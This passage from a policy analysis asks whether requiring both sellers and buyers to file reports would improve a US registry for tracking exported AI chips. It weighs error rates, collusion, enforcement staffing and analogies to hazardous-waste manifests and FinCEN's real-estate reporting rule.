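The number of concealed transfers is the hardest of these inputs to guess. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* adds up allegations of diverted or missing chips to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but treats the total as neither an upper nor a lower bound. Even an exact total wouldn't show how many sales those chips went through, or how many of those sales one party would have reported honestly.

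The formula also assumes that the two companies make their mistakes independently. If the cloud company copies a wrong serial number from the distributor's packing list, the filings match and nobody gets an alert. Copying therefore reduces false alarms but leaves wrong numbers in the registry.

### One wrong digit in a rack

Large sales are more likely to fail because they contain more serial numbers. Suppose each number has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong in each filing. A rack of 72 accelerators needs 144 correct entries, 72 from each side, so the chance of at least one error is:

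1 − 0.999¹⁴⁴ = 0.13

About 13 percent of racks would fail to match, even though clerks got 999 numbers in every 1,000 right. The sale of 800 chips in the earlier example would fail about 80 percent of the time:

| Chips in the sale | Serial numbers in both filings | Chance that the filings disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 8 (one server) | 16 | 1.6% |
| 72 (one rack) | 144 | 13% |
| 800 (100 servers) | 1,600 | 80% |

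An authority can avoid most of this by disputing only the chips whose numbers differ, which would be one or two on average in the sale of 800.

The computer can often identify the kind of error, too. If a clerk mistypes one serial number, both companies still list 72 chips, but each list has one number with no match on the other. If a chip is missing, the seller lists 72 and the buyer 71. Two unmatched numbers that differ by one character probably belong to the same chip. But chips made one after another may have similar numbers, so the computer needs a way to check which numbers are real.

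### What the remedies do to the figures

The manufacturer can provide that check by giving the authority a list of every serial number it has used. A web form could then reject a number that belongs to no chip, or to a chip the seller isn't recorded as holding, and the clerk would correct it before filing. Grunewald and Fist would have companies email BIS a spreadsheet instead, which is simpler to set up, but errors would go unnoticed until somebody processed the file.

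If the list caught nine in ten wrong numbers, the error rate would fall from 0.1 to 0.01 percent per number, and the share of racks that failed to match from 13 to 1.4 percent. The form should use the list only to reject bad numbers, because a buyer given a list to tick could confirm 72 chips without looking at any of them.

Ignoring small differences in dates could reduce false alarms even more. Among the Swedish cattle reports that lacked a perfect match, 70 percent had a partner report that differed only in the date. If the same were true of the 394 false alarms, this would leave 118, but it could also hide a quick return and resale.

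A grace period would let companies correct their own mistakes. The computer would notify both companies that their filings didn't match, and officials would wait two weeks before looking at the case. Most honest companies would probably find the error in that time. But a company hiding chips would also learn of the mismatch, and could submit a false filing that matched.

The table applies these remedies in turn to the first example. It assumes that half of the alarms left after the date tolerance come from bad serial numbers, and that the manufacturer's list prevents nine in ten of those. It also assumes that companies correct eight in ten of the remaining honest errors during the grace period, and that in ten of the 50 dishonest cases they use it to hide what they did.

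| Remedies in use | False alarms | Real cases flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 394 | 50 | 11% |
| Date tolerance | 118 | 50 | 30% |
| Date tolerance and manufacturer's list | 65 | 50 | 43% |
| All of these and a grace period | 13 | 40 | 75% |

The grace period produces the cleanest list of alerts, but it is the only remedy in the table that misses real cases. The authority could catch some of these by recording which companies filed only after a reminder and inspecting a few of those companies.

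A quantity threshold, by contrast, would save work but make alerts more reliable only if smugglers preferred large sales. Suppose only transfers of more than 100 chips need reports, and 2,000 of the 10,000 transfers are that large. Without the other remedies, false alarms fall from 394 to about 79. But if concealment is as common in large sales as in small ones, the real cases also fall, from 50 to 10, and 11 percent of alerts are still real. A published threshold also gives smugglers a reason to prefer small sales.

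The authority could instead require a report on every sale and apply the threshold only when deciding what to follow up. Officials might ignore a single disputed chip but investigate once a company's disputed chips added up to 50 over three months. Small sales would stay in the registry. The authority could keep its threshold secret, as the IRS does.

### What the second filing would cost

BIS's November 2026 rule already requires sellers to report some chip sales, so buyers would do most of the extra work. American agencies have to estimate how long their forms take to complete, and several of BIS's estimates are useful for comparison.

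The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives current figures for licence applications and electronic export records. Another BIS notice, *Import, End-User, Delivery Verification Certificates and Firearms Entry Clearance Requirements* (2024), covers the delivery verification certificate, which BIS can make an American exporter get from the foreign recipient when it suspects a violation. The estimate for thermal cameras comes from BIS's *Thermal Imaging Camera Reporting*, a statement written in about 2009.

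| Form | Official time per filing | Time for 10,000 filings |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic export record | 3 minutes | 500 hours |
| Delivery verification, import certificates and firearms clearance | 1 to 30 minutes, about 8 on average | 1,400 hours |
| Export licence application | 29.7 minutes | 4,950 hours |
| Thermal camera report | 1 hour | 10,000 hours |

The eight-minute average is the notice's total of 1,630 hours divided by 11,776 respondents, assuming each files once. It covers three kinds of paperwork, so it is only a rough guide to how long a delivery certificate takes.

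The camera report is the most similar to a chip report because it includes serial numbers. BIS asked some exporters how long it would take, and they estimated 15 minutes to pull the data and 45 minutes to check it and send it in. That hour is probably too long for one chip sale, because each camera report covers half a year of exports. The three minutes for an ordinary export record is probably too short, since that record doesn't need a list of serial numbers.

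Even if each filing took an hour, 10,000 filings would take the equivalent of five or six full-time workers across all buyers. At $50 an hour, each sale would cost the buyer an extra $50, about a thousandth of the price of one H100.

The official estimates don't seem to allow for the time needed to learn a new rule or change a company's software. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, a 2023 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that a registry with random inspections would need about one full-time employee at each exporting company. That may be reasonable for a server maker that ships every day. A cloud company that buys a few racks a year should need much less, though its time reading the rules would be spread over very few filings.

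Buyers would also get little in return. BIS introduced the camera reports so that exporters could stop applying for licences, and it expected 60 hours of reporting a year to replace about 1,750 hours of applications. A second chip filing would not replace any licence applications if BIS just added it to the seller's. BIS could limit it to sales under the November 2026 exemption, where a report already replaces a licence. Even then, the buyer would do the extra paperwork, but it would usually be the seller who no longer had to apply for a licence.

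Alerts would create more work for both companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimates that its form for disclosing possible violations takes 2 hours and 50 minutes on average. Explaining a mistyped number should be quicker, so that is a reasonable upper limit for most false alarms. If both companies spent that long on each of the 444 alerts, they would need about 2,500 hours in total. That is more than the roughly 1,300 hours buyers would spend on all 10,000 filings at eight minutes each.

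### Who would follow up the alerts

BIS expected its staff to spend about an hour reviewing each thermal camera report. If they spent as long on each of the 10,000 extra chip filings, BIS would need five or six more people just to read them. A computer can match the filings, so officials would only have to review the alerts.

If an official spent two hours on each alert, comparing invoices and writing to the companies, the 444 alerts would take 888 hours, about half of one person's 1,800-hour working year. BIS could probably manage that without a large budget increase.

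Visits are a much bigger problem. BIS relies on export control officers stationed abroad to check on foreign buyers, and those officers cover every kind of controlled product. There were 12 in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), and 25 by the time of BIS's budget request for fiscal year 2027, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*.

If a visit takes 40 hours, including travel and a written report, visiting the sites behind all 444 alerts would take 17,760 hours, the full working time of about ten of the 25 officers. With all the remedies in the table, 53 alerts would remain, and visiting those sites would take little more than one officer's time. Date tolerance and better forms could therefore save BIS more staff time than it could easily add by hiring.

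New alerts would also compete for staff time with leads that BIS already has. *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that analysts were already identifying more suspicious companies than the staff could inspect. An extra 444 leads would help only if they were better than the ones officials would otherwise pursue, and at 11 percent they might not be.

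BIS's request included 290 more enforcement agents, 57 posts for generating leads and prosecuting cases, and 40 more officers abroad, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. Torres (2026) reports in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* that the total request was $450 million, compared with $235 million enacted for 2026. Congress decides how much of the requested money BIS gets.

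Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that fines would cover the cost of new agents, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). That argument is weaker for agents who spend their time on false alarms, because an honest typing mistake is unlikely to lead to a large fine.

GAO found that BIS had 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024 but no long-term workforce plan, which is one reason it is hard to say how many people BIS would need for chip alerts. IAPS estimated that a one-sided chip registry with random inspections would cost BIS $10 million to $12 million a year, mostly for staff. That is about a fifth of the $54.7 million that BIS had for export enforcement in 2024, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025).

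The same officers could instead inspect chips at random. IAPS calculated that if a million controlled chips were abroad, BIS could check 500 at random and be 90 percent confident of detecting the loss of 10,000. That estimate looks cautious, because if one chip in 100 were missing, a random sample of about 230 would give that confidence, and 500 would give more than 99 percent. But random checks would probably miss a single stolen rack, whereas an unpaired filing could lead officials directly to it.

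### The errors in a one-sided registry

As in the debate over derivatives, supporters of two-sided reporting can reply that a one-sided rule only hides the errors. If only sellers filed and 2 percent of their 10,000 reports were wrong, there would still be about 200 wrong reports, with no buyer reports to check them against.

Some of those errors would cause trouble later. If the distributor mistyped a serial number and the chip turned up in Shenzhen, officials would not find its number in the registry. If it entered the wrong company number, officials would question a company that had never bought the chips. By then the clerk who made the mistake might have left, and correcting it would take much longer than in the week of the sale.

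But the reply is only half right, because buyers make mistakes too. In the first example, 199 of the 394 false alarms involve an error in the seller's filing, so investigating them would improve the records that a seller-only registry depends on. The other 195 involve only buyers' errors, which would not exist without the second filing.

Officials can also find some of the seller's errors without a filing from the buyer. Checking the seller's filing against the manufacturer's list works just as well with one filing as with two. Many wrong dates do little harm, since officials can still trace a chip if the registry dates its sale to Tuesday instead of Monday.

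Under the assumptions in the table of remedies, dates account for about 140 of the sellers' 199 errors, and the manufacturer's list would catch another 27. That leaves about 33 wrong reports, most of which name the wrong company or get another detail of the sale wrong. Correcting them would hardly justify 10,000 extra filings.

The case for the second filing therefore rests mainly on the 50 concealed transfers. If the buyer did not report 30 of them and the seller did not report the other 20, a two-sided rule would add those 20 to a seller-only registry and flag the 30 as unconfirmed.

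## What if seller and buyer both stay silent or tell the same lie?

In the last section's example, each of the 50 concealed transfers had one honest party, whose filing exposed the other. A smuggler would rather deal with someone who will help hide the sale. If the distributor in Singapore secretly sells ten servers to a Chinese company and neither reports it, officials have no filings to compare. The distributor could also claim to have sold the servers to a Malaysian shell company. If the shell company reports receiving them, the two filings will agree on every serial number.

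The hardest objection to two-sided reporting is that the seller and buyer can collude. Matching their reports reveals only disagreements, so it flags an honest clerk's typo but misses a well-planned smuggling deal in which both stay silent or tell the same lie.

### When both parties fail together

In the earlier example of 10,000 transfers, sellers failed to report 5 percent and buyers failed to report 10 percent. The two failures were independent, so neither side reported 50 transfers. Suppose the same failure rates have a correlation of 0.5. Correlation measures how closely two things go together, with 0 meaning no link. The share of transfers that neither side reports is then:

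0.05 × 0.10 + 0.5 × √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.0377

The number of transfers that neither party reports rises from 50 to 377. When a seller doesn't file, the buyer now also fails to file about three times in four, up from one in ten.

The dual-system formula estimates how many transfers neither side reported, but it becomes less accurate as more sellers and buyers stay silent together. Both parties report 8,877 transfers, only the seller reports 623 and only the buyer reports 123. The formula gives 623 × 123 / 8,877, or about 9 unreported transfers. This estimate is too low because the formula calculates the sellers' reporting rate using only the transfers that buyers report. Sellers report 98.6 percent of those, which is higher than their rate across all transfers.

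The number of unpaired filings also falls, from 1,400 to 746. An official who saw only the filings might think companies had become more honest.

| Correlation between the failures | Reported by neither side | Formula's estimate | Reported only by the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 450 |
| 0.25 | 213 | 26 | 287 |
| 0.5 | 377 | 9 | 123 |
| 0.69 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows the highest correlation these failure rates allow. In that case, buyers stay silent about every sale that sellers hide, so buyers' filings add nothing to a seller-only registry.

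Nobody has measured this correlation for chips, and 0.5 is only an illustration. The correlation is probably low among large companies that sometimes forget a form, and very high among smugglers. The table also leaves out shared lies, which would be counted among the matched pairs.

### Why large firms find it harder to collude

Tax authorities have a similar problem with wages. An employer and a worker could both report a salary of $30,000 when the real one is $50,000, and share the tax they save. *Why can modern governments tax so much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2016) accepts that employer reporting would be useless if such collusion were easy. It argues that a firm with many employees and accurate records cannot sustain the collusion, because any employee could reveal it.

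An earlier version, Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2015), sets out the model in detail. If everyone in a firm could promise never to talk, they would report no wages and pay no tax. But an employee might reveal the truth by mistake, after a quarrel with the boss, or out of conscience. If each of N people who know the truth has an independent chance ε of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is:

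1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

Suppose hiding some wages saves $40 in tax, and a firm that gets caught has to pay the $40 plus a $40 fine. Cheating then saves money on average only if the chance of getting caught is below 50 percent. If each person who knows has a 1 percent chance of talking, the chance of exposure is about 5 percent with five people. With 69 people, it reaches 50 percent and cheating stops being worthwhile.

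An employee who talks needs records to prove the story. A large firm can't easily run its payroll, purchasing and planning without accurate books, and too many people use those books for the firm to hide them. A family shop that deals in cash may not keep any books.

Auditors who checked Danish firms at random found much less evasion in firms with more employees, which fits the theory. They detected an evasion rate of 4.7 percent in firms with no employees, but Kleven, Kreiner and Saez think the true rate was much higher. Large firms also differ from small ones in other ways, so the audits don't prove that the number of insiders explains the gap.

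A second filing can make collusion somewhat riskier even if it matches the first, because more people have to know the truth and keep quiet. Suppose five people at the distributor know that a sale is false, and a second filing would require five more at the cloud company to go along with it. If each person has the same 1 percent chance of exposing the lie, the risk of exposure rises from about 5 to nearly 10 percent. The second filing adds much less risk if the buyer is a shell company with one director and no real business to record.

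The model also shows that a large firm can cheat if each employee knows only about their own work, because the firm can limit the lie to a few people and keep everyone else's records accurate. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez compare this to illegal corporate tax shelters, which only a few key accountants may understand. Similarly, a server maker with thousands of employees could have only a handful who knew that one customer was a front.

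Rewards can make it harder for a colluding seller and buyer to trust the few people involved. The IRS pays informants 15 to 30 percent of the tax recovered in some large cases. Grunewald and Fist want Congress to create a similar scheme for export violations, open to foreigners as well as Americans. They point to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, which has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 informants and received reports from at least 130 countries. Under such a scheme, a clerk in Malaysia who had to file a false chip report could earn a reward by telling BIS.

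### The diversion cases of 2025 and 2026

By November 2026, prosecutors had charged 17 people in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to the Department of Justice (2026). These charges are only accusations, and they probably make collusion look more common than it is. Prosecutors often charge people with conspiracy, which requires an agreement, while a distributor that carelessly sold chips to a smuggler might never appear in court.

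In the most prominent case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others in March 2026 with diverting billions of dollars' worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026). The Department of Justice alleges that the co-founder and a manager in Taiwan directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order the servers, supposedly for that company's own use, and that the servers then went on to China. Supermicro told Fox News that the alleged conduct violated its policies.

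If the allegations are true, the people arranging the deal at Supermicro and at its customer, a Southeast Asian company, were working together, even though Supermicro itself had good reason to avoid an illegal sale. Supermicro's filing would have named the Southeast Asian company, and that company's filing would have agreed. Neither the company nor its Chinese customers would have had a reason to report the onward shipment. Requiring a filing from the buyer as well as the seller would probably have changed nothing, unless somebody at the Southeast Asian company had refused to sign it.

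The case also fits the theory's warning about secrets that only a few people know. Supermicro is a large company with many records, but the indictment accuses particular people, and the alleged scheme included false documents, according to MCAC's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors added a Chinese electronics executive to the case. The new indictment alleges that the defendants diverted servers partly for Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company with about 50,000 GPUs unaccounted for, and its customers (Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). The executive allegedly financed the purchases and used companies he controlled to hide whom the orders were for (Scribner, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling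 scheme*, 2026). Megaspeed was not one of the three defendants. The Supermicro co-founder was awaiting trial, and the department described the other two defendants as fugitives.

If that allegation is true, a front company and Megaspeed would have had no conflicting interests when servers passed between them. They could have filed matching reports or none at all. Honest staff at the server maker might have wanted to know who the real customer was, but the front company's filing would only have repeated the name on the order.

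The Commerce Department opened the wider Megaspeed investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, then asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police checked a Megaspeed site and interviewed the company's chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. Its November statement did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

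Tom's Hardware reported that American officials had noticed a mismatch between the number of chips Megaspeed imported and the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed. That comparison was the useful one, though chip-level filings from Megaspeed could have helped the agents who visited. A second account of the original sale, which nobody seems to dispute, would have added little.

In Singapore's own case, over servers worth $390 million, the sellers and buyers are more likely to have had opposed interests. The suspects allegedly misrepresented where the servers would end up, so their suppliers may have been victims. The suppliers could have reported the sales honestly, but buyers who had lied about the destination on an order would probably have lied again in a filing. Fortune (2025) reports that Singapore began investigating after an anonymous tip-off. The tip may have come from an insider,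 as Kleven, Kreiner and Saez would predict, or from a competitor.

In another case, the accused ran the exporting company, ALX Solutions in California. In August 2025, prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with sending tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia (investingLive, 2025). Under a seller-only rule, ALX would have been responsible for filing. A second filing by the buyer could have exposed ALX if a recipient along the way was an honest company. If the recipients were partners in the scheme, they would have stayed silent too.

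Grunewald and Fist's draft wouldn't require a report on a sale between two American companies inside the United States. If ALX bought its chips that way, the registry might never have listed ALX as their holder. Covering domestic sales would fix that without requiring a second filing.

A case in Texas shows how people might prepare a shared story. The Department of Justice alleges that, after officials detained some of the equipment, one defendant joined conversations about giving American authorities false information on the final customer. If so, a second filing might have repeated the false name. According to the department, that defendant and one other had not been convicted as of January 2026, while a third was awaiting sentencing.

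In a separate March 2026 case, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips to China through Thailand, according to NTD's *Chinese National and 2 US Citizens Charged With Conspiring to Smuggle AI* (2026). They allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of equipment. An honest seller's interests would have been opposed to theirs, but a buyer who planned to send the chips to China could still have filed a report that matched the seller's.

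A buyer's filing would help most when a dishonest seller deals with an honest buyer, but none of these cases clearly fits that description. More often, someone involved in the diversion seems to have bought the chips in an apparently normal sale, then passed them to people who also had reasons to hide the transfer. The buyer's and seller's filings for the first sale could match, and both parties to the second could leave it unreported.

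### Records that somebody else keeps

Regulators could compare the two filings with records that neither party controls. Malaysian customs might have a record of the cloud company's servers leaving the country, and a shipping company might know that the crates went to Hong Kong. But these records are an independent check only if the information in them didn't come from the seller or buyer. If a freight company copies the contents of a crate from the sender's paperwork, its record will repeat any lie the sender told.

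Electricity is harder to fake. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so the cloud company's 100 servers would need about a megawatt at full load. If its building had only a 200-kilowatt connection, officials would have good reason to visit, even if the distributor's filing matched the cloud company's.

Repairs can also reveal where a chip is. If the registry listed a chip in Malaysia and a company in another country sent it to the designer for repair, the designer could tell the authority. A smuggler's customer could avoid this by using an unofficial repair shop, but would lose the designer's help.

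Companies can make some checks themselves, and sellers have staff and sales records that BIS lacks. Fortune, citing The Information, reported that Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell to check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought. But in the Supermicro case, some of the people accused of diversion worked for the seller, so officials would sometimes need to send their own inspectors. Grunewald and Fist also think smugglers can easily fool manual inspections.

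An independent record would also repair the estimate of unseen transfers. Suppose officials had customs data on a random 2,000 of the 10,000 transfers, whether or not anyone had reported them. With a correlation of 0.5, the registry would contain about 1,925 of the 2,000. It lists 9,623 transfers in all, so the estimated total would be:

9,623 × 2,000 / 1,925 ≈ 9,998

That gives an estimate of about 375 unseen transfers, close to the true 377. The estimate from the two sets of filings alone was 9. The customs data would also identify about 75 of the unseen transfers. The estimate is reliable only if customs officers are as likely to record a smuggled shipment as a legitimate one. If smugglers label chips as something else, it will again be too low, so random physical inspections would be better evidence than a sample of customs forms.

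### Making the last recorded holder responsible

A seller who stays silent risks more if the last recorded holder has to account for missing chips, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes.

Suppose the distributor secretly sells ten servers to China and neither party reports the sale. The registry still lists the distributor as the holder, which protects the buyer but exposes the distributor when an inspector asks to see the servers. The distributor can't produce them, and it can't blame the buyer without admitting the sale.

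If an honest distributor remained responsible for the 100 servers it sold to the cloud company until the cloud company filed, it would have a strong reason to insist on the filing. It could take a deposit and return it once the registry listed the cloud company as the holder. BIS would then have help from sellers in countries where it has very few officers. If the distributor's own report ended its responsibility, it would have much less reason to care whether the cloud company filed.

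This would prompt careless buyers to report and make it riskier for a seller to hide a deal. But a shell company could still file promptly, take responsibility for all 800 chips and then disappear. The distributor would have complied with the rule, even though the last recorded holder could no longer be found.

One remedy is to keep the seller partly responsible if it failed to check who the buyer was. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the November 2026 rule already requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including direct or indirect ownership by people in embargoed countries. A registry could use the same ownership information to find sales between companies with a common owner. Officials should treat two matching filings from such companies as one account of the sale. Ownership checks would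 still miss a front company whose real owner used somebody else's name.

Holding buyers responsible for the chips they register could also discourage honest buyers from filing. A small firm that registered 60 used chips would have to answer for them if they were stolen, while a firm that never registered would not. The authority would need a way to release holders who weren't at fault for losing their chips. Smugglers would try to use it too, so a company that reported a theft should have to provide evidence and let inspectors count its remaining chips.

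## Can one filing, confirmed by the other party, do the same work?

Two-sided reporting makes two companies enter the same 800 serial numbers and then explain any mismatches caused by typing errors. US hazardous waste rules have both parties sign a single document, and a 2026 rule on house sales assigned the filing to one party from a list. A chip rule could use either approach, but officials would lose some of the independence that makes comparing two filings useful.

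### A document that travels with the waste

Before a truck takes away a factory's used solvent, the factory fills in a manifest, a form that describes the waste and names a facility with a permit to handle it. The factory signs the form, gets the driver's signature and keeps a copy. The other copies travel with the waste. The receiving facility signs when the waste arrives and submits the manifest to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose online system lets the factory look up the signed version.

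Under the eCFR, a large producer of waste that has no signed copy of the manifest 45 days after the truck left must contact the carrier or the receiving facility to find out why. If it still has none at 60 days, it must send the EPA an "exception report" with the manifest and an account of its search. A smaller producer must also report at 60 days but needn't describe a search. According to the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, these deadlines leave time for the EPA to type in paper manifests.

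The receiving facility has to report some problems too. EPA's *Paper Manifest Sunset Rule; Modification of the Hazardous Waste Manifest Regulations* (2026) lists three kinds of trouble report, and each would have an equivalent in the distributor's sale of 100 servers:

| Problem | Who reports it | Equivalent for the servers |
|---|---|---|
| No signed copy comes back | Sender | The distributor reports that the cloud company never signed |
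| The type or quantity is significantly different | Receiver | The cloud company reports 90 servers, not 100 |
| Waste arrives without a manifest | Receiver | The cloud company reports servers that came with no document |

A facility has 15 days to report waste that arrives without a manifest, according to the law firm site hbc.law. That duty matters most for chips because it covers cases where the seller never starts the form.

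Together, these reports can reveal the same missing filings as matching can, provided one party is honest. They also save officials work, because the sender makes the first enquiries. If buyers forgot to sign for one chip sale in 20, every 10,000 sales would leave about 500 unsigned documents. The distributor would probably settle most of them by phone before BIS had to look into them.

The manifest works best for detecting a load that disappears between two lawful businesses. In the case of the 2,400 H100s, the Malaysian shell company could have signed for the chips on the day they arrived, giving the seller proof of delivery. The later shipment to China would have had no manifest, and the Chinese recipient would not have reported that.

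Borders complicate this system too. When waste leaves the United States, the American exporter submits the top copy of the manifest, and the importing country has to consent to the shipment. BIS might similarly need Malaysia's help to make the cloud company sign.

### What went wrong in the waste database

The EPA launched its e-Manifest system in 2018 and wanted facilities to submit 75 percent of manifests electronically by 2022. By September 2024 they were submitting less than 0.5 percent electronically, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General (2026). Someone had to retype nearly all the rest from paper forms.

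The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's e-Manifest System* (2026) found many errors in manifests from 2022 to 2024. About 40 percent of the roughly 356,000 different identity numbers for waste producers were invalid, and about half of the 1,300 numbers for receiving facilities were too. About 800 manifests listed more than 1,000 tons of waste, which is more than a shipping container can hold, and four of them listed close to a million tons.

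These figures overstate the database's problems because they count identity numbers, not shipments. The invalid producer numbers covered only about 1 percent of the tonnage, according to the trade publication Waste Dive, since many belonged to very small producers. But invalid numbers for small companies would be a serious problem in a chip registry. The second-hand dealer's dozen customers are small, and officials would need to know which of them had a particular chip.

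Corrections give another measure of error, though a rough one because they include only mistakes that somebody noticed. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Tracking manifest submissions provides information about early adopters of electronic manifests* compared about 4.5 million manifests with 345,209 corrections filed between January 2023 and April 2025. Companies corrected 6 percent of electronic manifests and 7.7 percent of the others. The electronic rate then rose to 20 percent in the last months of the study, but very few manifests were electronic, so that rise may not mean much.

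In March 2026 the EPA proposed to end paper manifests two years after it issues a final rule, which Waste Dive expects could come in January 2027. The waste industry objects that small producers and sites with poor internet connections would struggle without paper. A chip authority could require electronic forms from the start, since companies that run AI servers can presumably file online.

### One filer, chosen from a list

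The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, wrote a rule for homes that companies and trusts buy without an ordinary mortgage. Lenders already watch for suspicious mortgage customers, but nobody has to do the same for a cash sale. FinCEN's *Residential Real Estate Frequently Asked Questions* explain how the rule picks exactly one filer. The duty falls on the first of these people involved in the sale:

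1. The closing or settlement agent named on the closing statement
2. The person who prepares that statement
3. The person who files the deed with the records office
4. The company that insures the buyer's title
5. The person who pays out the most money
6. The person who checks the title
7. The person who prepares the deed

If a sale has no settlement agent and no closing statement, for instance, the lawyer who files the deed has to report it. The buyer and seller can't file unless they do one of the seven jobs professionally. If nobody does any of these jobs, the sale doesn't need a report.

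The filer therefore usually has no stake in hiding who bought the house. It also has some power over the buyer, because FinCEN doesn't accept incomplete reports and suggests that a professional who can't get the required information consider declining the job. But the filer can generally rely on what other people tell it unless it knows of a reason to doubt them, so a convincing lie would still end up in the report.

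A chip rule could make the seller responsible for reporting first, then the buyer, the freight company and finally the operator of the data centre where the chips arrive. Each would have to report only if everyone before it was absent or beyond the authority's legal reach. In the example, the designer, server maker, distributor and cloud company would each report their own sales. If the dealer were in a country where BIS couldn't enforce the rule, its customers would have to report instead.

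This would settle who has to file, but it wouldn't expose someone who didn't. Under FinCEN's rule, the duty moves down the list only when nobody does a particular job, so if the settlement agent forgets to file, the title insurer has no duty to step in. Likewise, if the distributor hid its sale, the cloud company could truthfully say that reporting was the distributor's job.

The authority could fix this by shifting the duty to the buyer if the registry has no report after, say, 30 days. The cloud company would look up its new servers and file a report if the registry still listed them under the distributor. Most sales would then need only one report, and officials would get the buyer's account when the seller's was missing. This is close to the rule for waste that arrives without a manifest.

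Making the freight company first in line to report would more closely follow FinCEN's idea of using an outsider. But a freight company may know little about a crate of chips beyond the address on it.

FinCEN's rule has almost no track record. It applied to sales from 1 March 2026, with reports generally due 30 to 60 days after closing, according to FinCEN's *QRG Customer Information Fact Sheet*. A federal court in Florida had upheld the rule in February, but one in Texas struck it down on 19 March, before the first reports were due. The law firm Katten expects appeal courts will have to resolve the conflict.

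The Texas court held that the law lets FinCEN demand reports of suspicious transactions, but that FinCEN hadn't explained why house sales without a mortgage were suspicious as a class. FinCEN appealed on 11 May, according to another firm, Greenberg Traurig. The Florida case was also on appeal in August, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief against the rule. These disputes are about the rule's costs and benefits and FinCEN's power to require the reports, so they are a weak argument against choosing a filer from a list. But they suggest BIS would need clear legal authority before it made freight companies or data-centre operators report other people's sales.

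The cost may be modest. MLex's *US real estate rule far less burdensome than anticipated, compliance firm says* reported in August that complying with the rule appeared to cost far less than the government had projected, but the estimate came from a company in the compliance business.

### When one party files for both

The people on FinCEN's list could also agree on who would file. They had to put the agreement in writing, name the property and the parties in it, and keep a copy for five years. They needed a new agreement for every sale, even if the same two firms worked together each week. A filer could pay an outside company to prepare the report but remained responsible for it.

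The second-hand dealer could use agreements like these to file for its dozen customers. Those small firms wouldn't have to learn the rule, and if a report were missing, officials could ask for the agreement to see who had promised to file it. Signing twelve separate agreements is a nuisance, but a single blanket agreement would make it easier for the dealer and a customer to blame each other.

A cloud company should be more careful about letting the distributor file for it. If the distributor delivers 90 servers and reports 100 on behalf of both, the cloud company becomes the recorded holder of 10 servers it never received. It might discover this only when an inspector asks to see them.

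As with derivatives that a bank reports for its customer, the registry would have only one account of the sale. If it counted that account as two matching reports, the formula for estimating unseen sales would always give zero for sales reported this way, however many were hidden, because a distributor that hides a sale omits both the seller's and the buyer's report.

### What a click confirms

When the buyer only confirms the seller's record, the value of its answer depends on whether anyone looks at the chips first.

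In the earlier example, 199 of the sellers' reports on honest sales contain an error, and separate filings from buyers would expose almost all of them. If buyers confirm the seller's record instead, and only 30 percent of them check it against the delivery, they will dispute about 60 of the wrong reports and approve the other 139, which will stay in the registry as records that both the seller and the buyer have vouched for.

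The 30 percent is a guess, but errors in the waste database give some reason to expect careless approval. The receiving facility certifies each manifest as complete when submitting it, and the producer can look up the resulting entry and correct it. Hundreds of implausible volumes still got through, including some that conflicted with the unit of measurement printed on the form. This evidence is indirect, because most of the errors came from retyping a paper form that may have been right when the parties signed it.

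Signing can also become routine. According to the law firm Mitchell Williams, state officials compared a random selection of scanned manifests with the electronic records and in some cases found "signature on file" where an employee's name should have been. That may only have been a typist's shortcut. Since 2023, the EPA has let an office worker sign electronically for a colleague in the field, up to 24 hours after the colleague received the waste. This is practical, but the person who signs may never have seen the waste.

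Confirmation produces fewer false alarms than two separate filings, because the buyer doesn't enter serial numbers and so can't mistype them. It can also catch a wrong company number. If the distributor enters the wrong number for the buyer, the registry asks a company that bought nothing to confirm the sale, and that company will probably object.

Much of the time buyers would save by confirming a seller's filing, instead of submitting their own, is time they would otherwise spend checking the chips. If each confirmation took a minute, buyers would spend about 170 hours confirming 10,000 sales, compared with about 1,300 hours for separate filings. But a clerk who reads the serial numbers off 800 chips before confirming a sale has done most of the work of a separate filing.

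Replacing the buyer's own filing with a confirmation also helps a dishonest seller. If a distributor delivers 90 servers and reports 100, the false report goes through when a clerk at the cloud company confirms it without counting. With two separate filings, someone at the cloud company would have to write down the false number as well.

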